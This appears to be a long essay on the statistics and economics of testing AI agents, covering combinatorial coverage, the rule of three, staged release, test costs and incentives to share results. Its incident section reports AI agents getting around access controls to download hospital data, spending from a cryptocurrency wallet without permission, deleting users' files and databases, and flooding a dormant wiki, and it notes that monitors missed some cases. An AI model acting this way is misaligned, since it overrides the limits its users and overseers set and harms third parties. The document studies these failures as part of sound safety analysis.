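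*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that detecting a drop of ten percentage points in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop. Testing the 4,702 configurations at 100 runs each would take 470,200 runs, or almost 11 months at a minute per run. In Bhardwaj's experiments, stopping as soon as the evidence was clear reduced the number of runs by 78%. The same reduction here would shorten testing to about ten weeks. Detecting a harmful action that happens once in a thousand runs would take far more runs.

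Somebody or something also has to judge each run, which testers call the oracle problem. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei note that 1,000 test inputs are of little help if nobody knows what the system should do with them. The easiest check is to look for crashes, but that would miss an assistant emailing a salary list to a customer. Emailing the same list to the firm's accountant would be fine. Bhardwaj adds that an agent's task often has many acceptable outcomes rather than a single correct one.

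A firm can write some of its judgements down as fixed rules, such as never sending anything from the payroll folder outside the company. A similar approach in conventional smart card software, which combined built-in checks with covering arrays, found 80% to 90% of errors. But the rules will miss any harm that nobody anticipated.

Some settings have no natural list of values. Testers usually handle a long range by dividing it up. For an access system that opens at 9 am and closes at 5 pm, eight test times are probably enough to cover the 1,440 minutes in a day, most of them just before, at or just after opening and closing. It's much less obvious how to divide up all possible requests to an office assistant. A firm could describe each request by its length, language, urgency and type of attachment, and cover every pair of values from different attributes. But two requests with the same description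 may have very different effects on a model.

What the tests guarantee also depends on how the tester divides the inputs into parameters and values. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, illustrates this with altered pictures and altered questions. If each altered picture is one value and each altered question is another, pairwise coverage requires testing every picture with every question. If each alteration is instead split into its type and its severity, a smaller set of tests also reaches 100% pairwise coverage, but it covers only the simpler interactions.

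The order of events matters too, and an ordinary covering array ignores it. An assistant that reads a malicious email and then opens the payroll file is riskier than one that does these things in the opposite order. Testers can use a sequence covering array to test different orders. Ten events have 3,628,800 possible orders, but 14 tests can include every ordering of every three events, though other events may come between the three. This is harder with agents because the model chooses the next step, so the tester doesn't fully control the order.

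The method is also weaker against attackers. Most of the failures behind the interaction rule were accidents, which are more likely to involve common combinations than rare ones. An attacker can look for a rare one on purpose, and *Runaway Reaction* (2026) examines how individually harmless skills can be made to produce a chosen malicious behaviour. Older data are somewhat reassuring. Of 3,045 software flaws that let attackers knock a service offline, 93% required only a single condition and none required more than three. Such simple flaws are easier for testers to find too, but a firm that has covered 99% of pairs still leaves 1% for an attacker to search.

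The biggest gap is that nobody seems to have counted how many components must interact to cause agent failures, as NIST did for software. The HarnessRisk results show that model and harness interact, so some agent failures depend on at least two components, but they don't show how many failures need a third. Collecting the data would mean taking many real failures and removing components one at a time until each failure disappeared, with repeated runs at every step. Silent updates in public registries make that harder, because the configuration that failed may no longer exist.

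Until someone does this, any choice of *t* for agents is a guess. NIST's guide has a sensible procedure for such cases, in which testers start with pairs, move up to triples if the pairs reveal failures, and continue until a level reveals nothing new. The office assistant would need few enough tests to make this practical.

### Measuring what is left untested

Most firms won't build a covering array, but they can still measure the combinatorial coverage of their existing tests, which is the share of all combinations of *t* settings that appear in at least one test. They can calculate it without running the agent because it depends only on the list of configurations.

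Test coverage can be measured in more than one way. One of NIST's examples has four on/off settings and four tests. The settings form six pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations of values, for a total of 24. The tests include 19 of these, so coverage is 79%. But the tests include all four combinations for only two of the six pairs, so coverage by that stricter measure is 33%. Anyone who quotes a coverage figure should specify which measure it uses.

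Large test sets can still miss many combinations. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei examined 7,489 tests that engineers had written for a spacecraft with 82 settings. By the stricter count, the tests covered 82% of pairs. A purpose-built array would probably have covered all of them with fewer than a hundred tests, although the engineers had other aims, such as checking performance. For the 651 skills, 1,000 tests with ten skills each would cover at most 45,000 pairs, or 21%. Updating one skill would then require retesting all 650 pairs that include it, which would take at least 73 more tests.

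Test sets that cover more combinations do seem to find more faults, at least in ordinary software. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, compared more than 270,000 test sets for eight open-source programs, some with planted faults and others with real ones. Of the measures they tried, the share of value combinations covered best predicted how many faults a set would catch, and it worked best for triples. On average it accounted for 59% of the variation in faults caught, but this ranged from almost nothing for one version of a file-compression program to 95% for a text-search program. The sets contained between 2 and 50 tests, and larger sets both cover more combinations and catch more faults, so some of the relationship probably reflects size alone.

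The evidence for AI models is thinner and more disputed. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes methods that try to cover combinations of neurons inside a network, but *M$^3$-Test* cites evidence that covering more neurons doesn't always find more defects. Cody and colleagues had better results covering combinations of data features. They trained a classifier on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. At 45 degrees, it recognised 49% of the images whose pairs of features had all occurred in training, and only 18% of the rest. But this depended on one of the four features, which changed as the digits turned, and without it coverage had no correlation with error. A firm that leaves an important setting out of its coverage measure could therefore score very well and learn very little. Qin and colleagues mention two recent uses of combinatorial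 testing on language models. For agents, Bhardwaj proposes measuring coverage of tools, decision paths and other aspects of a run, which is closer to what a deployer needs than a list of installed skills.

Coverage measures the share of combinations tested, not the probability of failure, so 95% coverage doesn't mean a 5% chance of trouble. NIST suggests that the risk is presumably small when coverage is high, which is reasonable for software that behaves the same way every time and fails on few settings. Even then, the untested 5% might all be harmless, or it might include the one pair of settings that exposes payroll data. An agent can also fail on the tested 95% if it happened to behave well during the test. *TestifAI* (2026) points out that these methods cover combinations without predicting how they affect a model's behaviour.

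Coverage also doesn't measure how often people use a combination or how much a failure would cost. Suppose a firm has two untested pairs of skills, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per use of causing a $50,000 loss. The firm uses one pair 1,000 times a year and the other once a year. The expected losses are $5,000 and $5 a year, but both pairs lower the coverage figure by the same amount. To decide which pair to test first, the firm needs to know how often its agents use each one.

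## Sampling real use before and after release

A firm can test its agents on a random sample of tasks and configurations, drawn in proportion to how often each occurs in real use, instead of covering combinations. It then runs the sample and counts the failures. If 8% of requests to office assistants involve invoices, about 8% of the tests will too. A pair of skills that deployers use 1,000 times a year will get about 1,000 times as many tests as a pair they use once a year.

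*Cleanroom Software Engineering* (Mills, Dyer and Linger, 1987) describes a development method at IBM in which a program's specification includes a probability distribution of how people will use it. Testers draw their tests from that distribution. Because users see only the failures when a program runs and not the errors in its code, Mills and colleagues measure quality by the time between failures in representative use.

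### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that one run is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tester who has seen *n* clean runs can ask how high *p* could be before that result became implausible. With the usual cut-off of 5%, the highest plausible *p* satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

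Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, a tester would see *n* clean runs in a row less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). A surgeon with 100 such operations can rule out only a complication rate above about 3%.

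The number of possible configurations does not affect how precisely a random sample measures the average failure rate. Similarly, a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people is about as accurate for a large country as for a city. If 30,000 runs randomly sampled from real use of the office assistant are all clean, its average failure rate is below 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence, even though those runs can include at most 0.24% of its 12,582,912 configurations. Three million clean runs would put the rate below 1 in a million with the same confidence.

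If each run takes one minute, 30,000 runs done one after another take 21 days and 3 million take 5.7 years, but a firm can run many copies at once. A sample of 30,000 runs is still useful if one fails. With one failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 6,300, compared with 1 in 10,000 with none.

### What the average hides

A configuration that accounts for 1 in 100,000 uses would appear an average of 0.3 times in 30,000 runs, with a 74% chance of not appearing at all. Even if it failed every time, it would add only 1 in 100,000 to the average failure rate, a tenth of the 1 in 10,000 limit that the tester has just established. If deployers around the world ran the assistant a million times a day, ten of those runs would fail because of this configuration, possibly all at the same firm.

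The table shows what 30,000 clean runs establish about a single configuration, assuming that it turns up as often as expected.

| Share of use | Expected runs | Failure rate ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,000 | above 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 300 | above 1 in 100 |
| 0.1% | 30 | above about 1 in 10 |
| 0.01% | 3 | above about 6 in 10 |
| 0.001% | 0.3 | none |

An average over sampled use is most useful to a platform or model developer, which sees the whole population of users, and least useful to a firm with unusual needs. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, make the same point about ordinary programs. A program's reliability varies considerably from one user to another, and they knew of no way to test it in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

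A tester can partly fix this by sampling some groups more heavily, but only groups it has thought of in advance. If 1% of use involves both the mail skill and the payroll skill, an ordinary sample of 30,000 includes about 300 such runs. A firm that worries about payroll data could draw 30,000 runs from that group alone and get the 1-in-10,000 limit for the group. It would have to give those runs less weight when calculating the overall average.

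### When the limit doesn't hold

The limit applies to the pattern of use the tester sampled, and that pattern can change. Suppose a marketplace promotes the configuration that always fails, and that configuration's share of use rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. The average failure rate is now at least 1 in 100, a hundred times the limit, even though no component has changed.

Attackers cause a more extreme shift, because they choose the input and sometimes the configuration. An ordinary day's email might contain no malicious messages, so an agent could pass 30,000 realistic tests and still be easy to attack. Measuring that risk takes separate tests with planted attacks, as in HarnessRisk.

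The runs also have to be independent. A firm that writes 300 tasks and runs each one 100 times has 30,000 runs. But if each task nearly always turns out the same way, the firm learns little more than it would from 300 runs, and the limit could be as weak as 1 in 100.

A ready-made benchmark may be a poor substitute for a sample of real use, because even a full run shows only how an agent does on the tasks the designers chose, and office workers may ask for quite different things. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed published results to find how many tasks an evaluator needs to reach the same conclusion as a full run about which of two agents is better. It took 15% of the tasks on one benchmark and 90% on another, and on a third even 95% wasn't enough. Huang limits these results to the benchmarks' fixed lists of tasks.

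Missed failures also weaken the limit. If the tester's checks catch only half of all failures, 30,000 apparently clean runs put the true failure rate below 1 in 5,000 rather than 1 in 10,000.

Updates are probably the most awkward problem for agents. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, argues that the conservative approach after any fix is to treat the program as new and count only the clean runs since then, because a bad fix can do unlimited damage. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 tasks a day, and one of the agent's components changes every week. The firm never gets more than 7,000 clean runs of the same agent, so by this standard it can never show a failure rate below about 1 in 2,300. Many component updates are unannounced, so the firm may not know when to restart the count. Starting from zero is arguably too strict for a small change to an invoice template,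 but the firm would need some other reason to believe the change was harmless.

The rule of three puts an upper bound on how often an agent fails, but not on how much each failure costs. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, failures that cost $50 each add half a cent to the expected cost of a run. Failures that cost $50 million each add $5,000, and a single one may bankrupt the firm.

### How low a rate testing can show

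Aircraft engineers ran into the limits of this method decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes a flight system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10 billion hours. On average, a tester would wait 1.14 million years to see a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

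They also examined whether testers could save time by fixing faults as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement. One experimental program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, 23 fixes would bring it to the required level, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

Agents are easier to test than flight systems in some ways. Butler and Finelli assumed that a tester could rarely afford more than ten copies of an expensive flight system, while a firm can rent thousands of copies of an agent. An office assistant also doesn't need to meet aviation standards. A well-funded tester can demonstrate failure rates as low as 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. At a million runs a day, however, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means 100 failures daily, so a widely used agent may need a lower rate that is much harder to demonstrate.

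Littlewood and Strigini put the difficulty in a memorable way. For someone who starts with no knowledge of a system's reliability, the chance that it survives another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without failure is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. Counting runs instead of hours, an agent with 30,000 clean runs has a 50:50 chance of getting through the next 30,000, and only about a 3% chance of getting through the next million. Someone with good evidence from elsewhere can be more optimistic, but then most of the confidence comes from that evidence. In one of their examples, a tester wants even odds of a million hours without failure but can test for only a thousand hours. The tester must essentially believe before testing starts that the system will run for a million hours without failing.

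Littlewood calculates that showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence, instead of 95%, takes about 46,000 trials without a failure, and says that the reactor protection software at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station went through a test of that size. But the trials weren't statistically representative of the demands the software would face in the reactor. After looking at all the evidence, the experts were willing to claim a failure rate no better than 1 in 1,000.

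Faults also differ enormously in how often they cause failures. In 1984 Adams published estimates for nine large IBM software products, which Littlewood reproduces. In each product, a single installation would meet any one of about a third of the faults about once in 5,000 years, while roughly 1% of faults or fewer each appeared about every 19 months. Mills and colleagues calculated from these data that removing more than 60% of the errors could reduce the failure rate by less than 3%. In the first of the nine products, the most active 2% of faults caused about two-thirds of the failures.

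Tests sampled from real use tend to find the faults that bother the most people first, which is a strong argument for this kind of sampling. It also explains why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. For one command and control system in Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

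Rare faults matter more when a product has many users. A fault that occurs once in 5,000 years on one installation will occur about 200 times a year across a million installations. Agents may not follow the IBM pattern, and a language model's errors are harder to separate into distinct faults. But if agents do have many rare failures, customer use may be the only sample large enough to find them.

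### Sampling after release

Some developers say that testing before release isn't enough. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, an OpenAI research post, Sheahan (2026) says there will inevitably be "unknown unknowns" that arise only when models meet the full range of real use. Sheahan proposes having AI models read users' responses to detect when something went wrong and work out what it was.

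Staged release limits the damage during this sampling. A developer gives a new version to a small share of users, watches for failures and expands the release if all seems well. Suppose users run an assistant a million times a day, and a new version causes a leak in 1 of every 10,000 runs. If the developer releases it to 1% of users for three days, it can expect about three leaks in 30,000 runs, with a 95% chance of at least one. Releasing it to everyone would cause about 300 leaks in the same three days.

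A failure that happens once in a million runs has only a 3% chance of appearing in that first stage, but it would occur about once a day after full release. The method also assumes that somebody notices a failure within three days, although a leaked salary list may go unnoticed for months.

Monitoring can shorten the delay. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions in situations such as transfers of sensitive data, and can stop a conversation. The system reviews the agent while it works, so a harmful action may be complete before the alert arrives. The guide warns that the system can miss problems and flag legitimate activity, and it tells developers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions.

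Testing on customers is attractive to a developer because the tasks are real, the configurations are the ones people use, and customers often pay for the runs. The developer still has to pay for monitoring, but it doesn't have to invent tasks or guess how often each one occurs. However, users and third parties bear the cost of failures. If each of the three leaks in the staged release costs its victims $5,000, they lose $15,000 in total, which may never appear in the developer's accounts. Some customers might accept the risk in return for early access or a discount, but the employees on a leaked salary list have no such choice, so their loss is an externality.

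Losses of this kind have already occurred. According to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an incident-monitor entry based on press reports, the GPT-5.6 Sol model deleted users' files and entire working databases without their consent. Mills and colleagues noted in 1987 that the cost of a failure after delivery includes the repair and the indirect costs to users, which "may be much larger". A developer that counted only its own repair costs would stop testing too early.

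### Incidents without a count of use

AI developers disclosed far more about misbehaving agents in 2026 than they had before. In July, OpenAI's models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then created a public page for such cases. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reported the first cases under OpenAI's new disclosure framework in September. By mid-October the page listed 19 incidents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, an internal model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, during a test, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet it had found and had no permission to use.

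These reports show that such failures happen, how they happen, and that detection can be slow. Most of the 19 incidents occurred in May or June, but OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. A chart of known incidents by month would therefore probably show fewer in the autumn even if the agents were behaving just as badly. In the hospital case, an automated grader didn't consistently flag the behaviour, so a firm that relied on similar checks might have recorded some of those runs as clean.

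Outsiders had to find some of the evidence. Researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the episode publicly. Mandatory reporting might not have helped much. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States wouldn't cover these events. A European code of practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report other serious harm. But those reports go to authorities, not the public, and the wiki posts don't fit the categories well, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure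 framework within weeks*.

The disclosures don't include the number of runs, so readers can't use them to calculate how often agents fail. Nineteen incidents would be a rate of 1 in 10,000 if there were 190,000 runs, but 1 in a billion if there were 19 billion. Readers also can't use the totals to compare companies. The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including 21 from Anthropic's published safety reports and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. The difference could equally mean that Anthropic's agents misbehave more or that Anthropic publishes more detail. The compilers also left out many of the cheating attempts in their own evaluations, and they say they can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

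In March 2026, OpenAI described five months of monitoring its internal coding agents, covering tens of millions of runs. IT Brief UK reported about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level in real use. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, moderate alerts occurred in at most 1 run in 20,000 and, by the rule of three, the rate of top-level alerts was below about 1 in 6.7 million.

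That disclosure is much more informative than a list of incidents, but it counts alerts, and the monitor may have missed some failures. OpenAI says the monitor caught every case that employees separately reported, which is encouraging, although employees may overlook the same subtle failures that a monitor does. The figures come from OpenAI's own staff writing software with its own agents, so they are weak evidence about a small firm that runs one of the same models in a different harness with twenty skills from a public catalogue.

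To be useful to that firm, an incident report has to identify the configuration as well as the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools among the details that could help explain an incident. If the report also included the number of runs with the same configuration, the firm could calculate a failure rate. After reading about a deleted database, it could then check whether its own assistant used the same harness and skills, and how many times other people had run that combination without losing anything.

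## The price of testing and when to stop

Few incident reports include the number of runs, so for now a firm that wants to know its own assistant's failure rate has to pay for its own test runs. Most of the price is the model provider's fee, which depends on how much text the model reads and writes.

### What a run costs

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a research project that runs many agents on the same tests and records the cost. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs with nine models and nine benchmarks, or $1.84 a run. That paid for one attempt at each task. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), eight attempts would raise the total to about $320,000. Repeats are worth having because performance on one customer-service benchmark fell from 60% on a single attempt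 to 25% when the agent had to succeed on all eight attempts.

Individual prices vary widely. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, found that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place in its general index, but Fable cost $7.63 per task and Astra cost $3.26. Astra cost $0.82 at its lowest effort setting. A chart that the blogger Simon Willison reproduced puts DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model, at about $0.03. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) recorded average costs of $0.69 to $1.11 per run on simulated banking tasks for ten versions of two harnesses. HAL's $1.84 reflects prices from September 2025 but is still a reasonable middle figure.

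An agent's configuration affects the cost of testing it as well as the result. Hugging Face cites a $22,000 sweep by a project called Exgentic, in which costs differed 33-fold between configurations on identical tasks. Agents that cost more to test don't reliably perform better. On one set of web tasks in HAL, an agent that cost $1,577 to test succeeded 40% of the time, while another that cost $171 succeeded 42%.

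### Why shortcuts save less on agents

Static tests, in which a model answers each question once without using tools, are much easier to shorten because they often have thousands of questions, many of which separate good models from bad in the same way. Hugging Face reports that researchers cut the computing needed for one large suite 100- to 200-fold and still ranked the models in nearly the same order.

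Agent benchmarks usually have only dozens or hundreds of tasks, so there is less repetition to remove. Each task also requires a long run, and its result can vary between attempts. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, got the best results by keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts had passed. If an agent passes a task with probability *p*, the amount of information the result gives about its ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is one half. A task that every agent passes can't help rank them. This filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, and Hugging Face puts the saving at 2 to 3.5 times.

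The shortened tests still ranked about 90% of pairs of agents correctly in harnesses that Ndzomga had left out when choosing the tasks. They predicted actual scores much less well. A correct ranking is enough for a firm choosing between two agents, but a firm estimating its losses needs the failure rate itself. The filter is also bad at finding rare harms. If a task triggers a leak once in a thousand runs, agents pass it 99.9% of the time, so the filter removes it.

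Testers can also save money by ending runs early. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a program to stop a run once success or failure looked nearly certain, which eliminated 13% to 26% of the steps. I would be wary of doing this in a safety test, because the agent might have done something unsafe, such as emailing out a salary list, in one of the steps that never ran.

### The bill for the office assistant

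Suppose the small firm from earlier writes 500 tasks for its office assistant and runs each one eight times. That makes 4,000 runs per configuration, which cost $7,360 at HAL's average price. The table applies this price to some of the plans from earlier sections.

| What the firm tests | Configurations | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One configuration | 1 | $7,360 |
| Every pair of settings | 12 | $88,320 |
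| Every pair of skills with every model and harness | 96 | $706,560 |
| Every pair among 651 public skills, ten at a time, in one model and harness | 4,702 | about $35 million |
| Every configuration of the assistant | 12,582,912 | about $93 billion |

These figures are illustrative, and the actual cost depends heavily on the model. Testing one configuration would cost $120 at 3 cents a run and about $30,500 at $7.63 a run. Even at 3 cents, the total in the last row would fall only to about $1.5 billion, so lower prices won't make exhaustive testing practical.

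The figures also leave out the cost of people's time. Paying someone $30 an hour to spend two minutes reading each of the 4,000 runs would add $4,000 per configuration.

Sampling from real use is much cheaper. Showing that the average failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 runs without a failure, which would cost $55,200 no matter how many configurations exist.

### When another test stops paying

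Suppose each test costs *c*, and the expected loss that remains after *n* tests is *K*/*n*, where *K* is a constant that is larger when more is at stake. The total cost to everyone is

*cn* + *K*/*n*.

One more test costs *c* and reduces the remaining loss by about *K*/*n*². Testing is worth it until these two amounts are equal, which happens at

*n* = √(*K*/*c*).

For example, suppose people will use the assistant 40,000 times before the firm replaces it, each failure costs $5,000, and the failure rate after *n* tests is 1/*n*. Then *K* is 40,000 × $5,000 = $200 million. At $2 per test, the best number of tests is √100,000,000 = 10,000. The tests cost $20,000, and the firm should expect four failures, which together cost another $20,000.

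A party that bears only a share *s* of the loss minimises *cn* + *sK*/*n* instead, so it stops at

*n* = √(*sK*/*c*).

The share depends on things like liability rules and contracts. With the same numbers as before:

| Share of the loss | Tests | Cost of tests | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| 1/4 | 5,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 |
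| 1/25 | 2,000 | $4,000 | $100,000 | $104,000 |
| 1/100 | 1,000 | $2,000 | $200,000 | $202,000 |

A party that bears a quarter of the loss therefore buys half the socially best amount of testing, which raises the total cost to only a quarter above the minimum. If it bears only a hundredth of the loss, the total cost is about five times the minimum, and other people bear nearly all of it.

Cheaper tests reduce both total spending on tests and the remaining loss, but only in proportion to the square root of the price. If the price of a test falls to a quarter of what it was, every party in the table buys twice as many tests and spends half as much in total, and the remaining loss halves.

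### Where K/n comes from and when it fails

The *K*/*n* form is an assumption, and nobody appears to have measured it for agents. Research on software reliability gives it some support. If a tester knows only that an agent has had *n* clean runs, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 1/(*n* + 1) chance that the next run will fail. Multiplying that by the number of uses and the cost of a failure gives roughly *K*/*n*.

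A separate argument applies when testers fix the faults they find. A fault that causes a failure in a fraction *λ* of runs escapes *n* tests with probability of about e^(−*λn*). Its expected contribution to the failure rate after testing is then *λ*e^(−*λn*), which is at most about 0.37/*n* for any *λ*. The contribution stays small because testing is likely to reveal common faults, and very rare ones seldom cause a failure. If there are many faults, their limits add up.

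But risk can fall more slowly than this. In the command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the failure rate fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of testing. If the remaining loss is *K*/√*n*, a party that bears a quarter of that loss does only about 40% of the best amount of testing.

More testing may not reduce some risks at all. If the tests include no malicious emails, for example, running more of them won't reduce the losses from attacks. Adding this fixed loss to the formula doesn't change the best number of tests, but it may mean that nobody should deploy the agent. Severe harms also make *K* hard to estimate, because it depends on the cost of a failure, and a firm that has never had such a failure can only guess at that cost.

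The formula also never gives zero as the best number of tests, because *K*/*n* becomes infinite at *n* = 0. But a real untested agent has a finite failure rate, and testing has start-up costs. Kapoor and colleagues say that setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week before they built shared software for it. A party that bears 1% of the loss might save only a few thousand dollars by testing, so a week of work could be enough to deter it from testing at all.

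### Dropping weak candidates early

A firm comparing several agents doesn't have to test them all equally. In successive halving, the tester runs a few tests on every candidate, drops the worse half, runs more tests on each of the rest, and repeats.

The firm could run each of the office assistant's 12 pairings of model and harness 500 times, then give the best six another 1,000 runs each and the best three another 2,000 each. That would take 18,000 runs and cost $33,120, compared with $88,320 for testing all 12 pairings in full.

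In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) tested successive halving on HAL's records. In one of the benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified Mini, agents try to fix real bugs in software projects. Fully testing 34 candidates on 48 of its tasks cost $5,399.89. The target was to pick, at least 80% of the time, an affordable agent that the data couldn't distinguish from the best affordable one. Successive halving met this target for $353.62, or 6.6% of the full cost, while testing every candidate on randomly chosen tasks cost $755.98. Across seven benchmarks, successive halving was the cheapest method on six and tied for cheapest on the other.

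The target was fairly lenient, because small benchmarks can't tell many agents apart. On the 48 tasks, one agent cost a fifth as much as the leader and scored 14.6 points lower, and even that gap could have been due to chance. With a quarter of the full budget, successive halving found the best affordable agent only 60.5% of the time, although its choices averaged 1.4 points below the best. The main experiment also assumed the tester knew the price of each run in advance. Without that knowledge, successive halving was cheapest on four of the seven benchmarks. I expect real savings to be smaller than the headline figure but still worth having.

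Finding rare harms is much harder than choosing a good agent. Suppose one candidate leaks data in 1 of 1,000 runs and another in 1 of 10,000. After 500 runs each, there is a 58% chance that neither has leaked anything, which leaves the tester no basis for preferring the safer one. The same test would reveal a 20-point difference in task success. Whichever agent the tester chooses still needs the 30,000 clean runs.

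Adaptive testing can still help if the firm has some idea where to look, such as skill pairs that a scanner has flagged or tasks that involve payroll. New tests can also be cheap. *SecProbe* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes security tasks for coding agents at about $0.64 each. Running 353 tasks once with each of nine models in each of two harnesses would cost about $5,000, or $0.79 per run. At those prices, a tester who sees something suspicious can afford to write a dozen new tasks to investigate it.

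### Testing again after an update

Updates make each test less valuable because its result applies for a shorter time. Suppose the firm replaces the assistant after every 10,000 uses instead of every 40,000, and has to test each version from scratch. *K* falls to $50 million, and the best number of tests per version falls from 10,000 to 5,000. With four versions over the same 40,000 uses, the firm runs 20,000 tests. These cost $40,000, and the firm should expect another $40,000 in losses, both twice what they were with a single version.

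Firms can save money by testing only for changes. In *DeltaSelect*, Conn (2026) looked for coding tasks whose single-run results tracked an agent's score on a full benchmark, and only 22 of 113 did so reasonably well. Conn then used a small fixed set of tasks to revise an agent's skills and instructions. The 13 evaluations cost $27.86 in total, or about $2 each.

The final version cost 58% less to run than the first, a drop clearly too large to be chance. It also scored about six points higher, but the test was too small to show whether that improvement was real. So a $2 test can detect a large change in an agent's running cost, but it won't detect a new leak that happens once in a thousand runs. Conn also warns that a firm has to measure a new baseline whenever the harness changes, because the old scores may no longer be comparable.

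Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind a service without telling customers. A small weekly or monthly test would catch some of these changes if they are large enough.

### Paying for the same result many times

Many firms probably pay to learn the same thing. Hugging Face describes an AI developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist who each pay for overlapping tests and then publish little more than a score, which the next tester can't build on.

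Test results are a public good, because one firm can use them without leaving less for anyone else. Suppose 100 firms run the same assistant, each with a *K* of $200 million. If each tests alone, it spends $20,000 and expects $20,000 in losses, for a total of $4 million across the firms. If they test together, *K* is effectively 100 times as large, so the best number of tests is 100,000, ten times what one firm would run alone. These tests cost $200,000 and leave each firm with $2,000 in expected losses, for a total of $400,000. Sharing cuts the combined cost by 90% and makes each firm's assistant safer.

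Every firm would like the others to pay for testing. A firm acting alone has no reason to run more than 10,000 tests, and it may run none if it expects someone else to publish results.

Researchers have already benefited from sharing: Ndzomga, Srinivasan and Menzies, and Conn all used test results that other people had paid for and published. Hugging Face promotes a common format called Every Eval Ever, which would make results easier to reuse. It also claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shortening tests combined. That seems optimistic for ordinary agent benchmarks, because using a result twice halves the cost per use, and Ndzomga's filter alone cuts costs by at least about half. The claim is more plausible for benchmarks that require training a model from scratch, because no general method exists for shortening them.

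Firms rarely run the same configuration of an assembled agent, which is the main obstacle to sharing test results. A result for one model and harness may be useful to thousands of firms, but a result for one set of ten skills may be useful to nobody else. Agents may also look up published test tasks instead of solving them, as Kapoor and colleagues found with a benchmark on Hugging Face, so it is probably better to publish the results and keep some of the tasks private.

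### Cheap automation and costly checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that too little checking could become a problem for the whole economy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result is

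expert's wage × time until the outcome is clear / expert's experience.

The time needed to verify a result can range from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for an investment. A firm automates a task when an agent is cheaper than a person, but it verifies the result only when verification costs less than the firm is willing to pay for safety. As automation gets cheaper, more tasks become worth giving to an agent but not worth checking. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Runaway Risk Zone".

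Suppose an agent makes a $50,000 mistake once in a thousand tasks, and having a person check its work takes ten minutes and costs $5 per task. Each check prevents an expected loss of $50, so it is clearly worth the $5. But a firm that would bear only 5% of the loss would spend $5 to avoid an expected loss of $2.50, so it rationally deploys the agent unchecked. Other people then lose an average of $47.50 per task.

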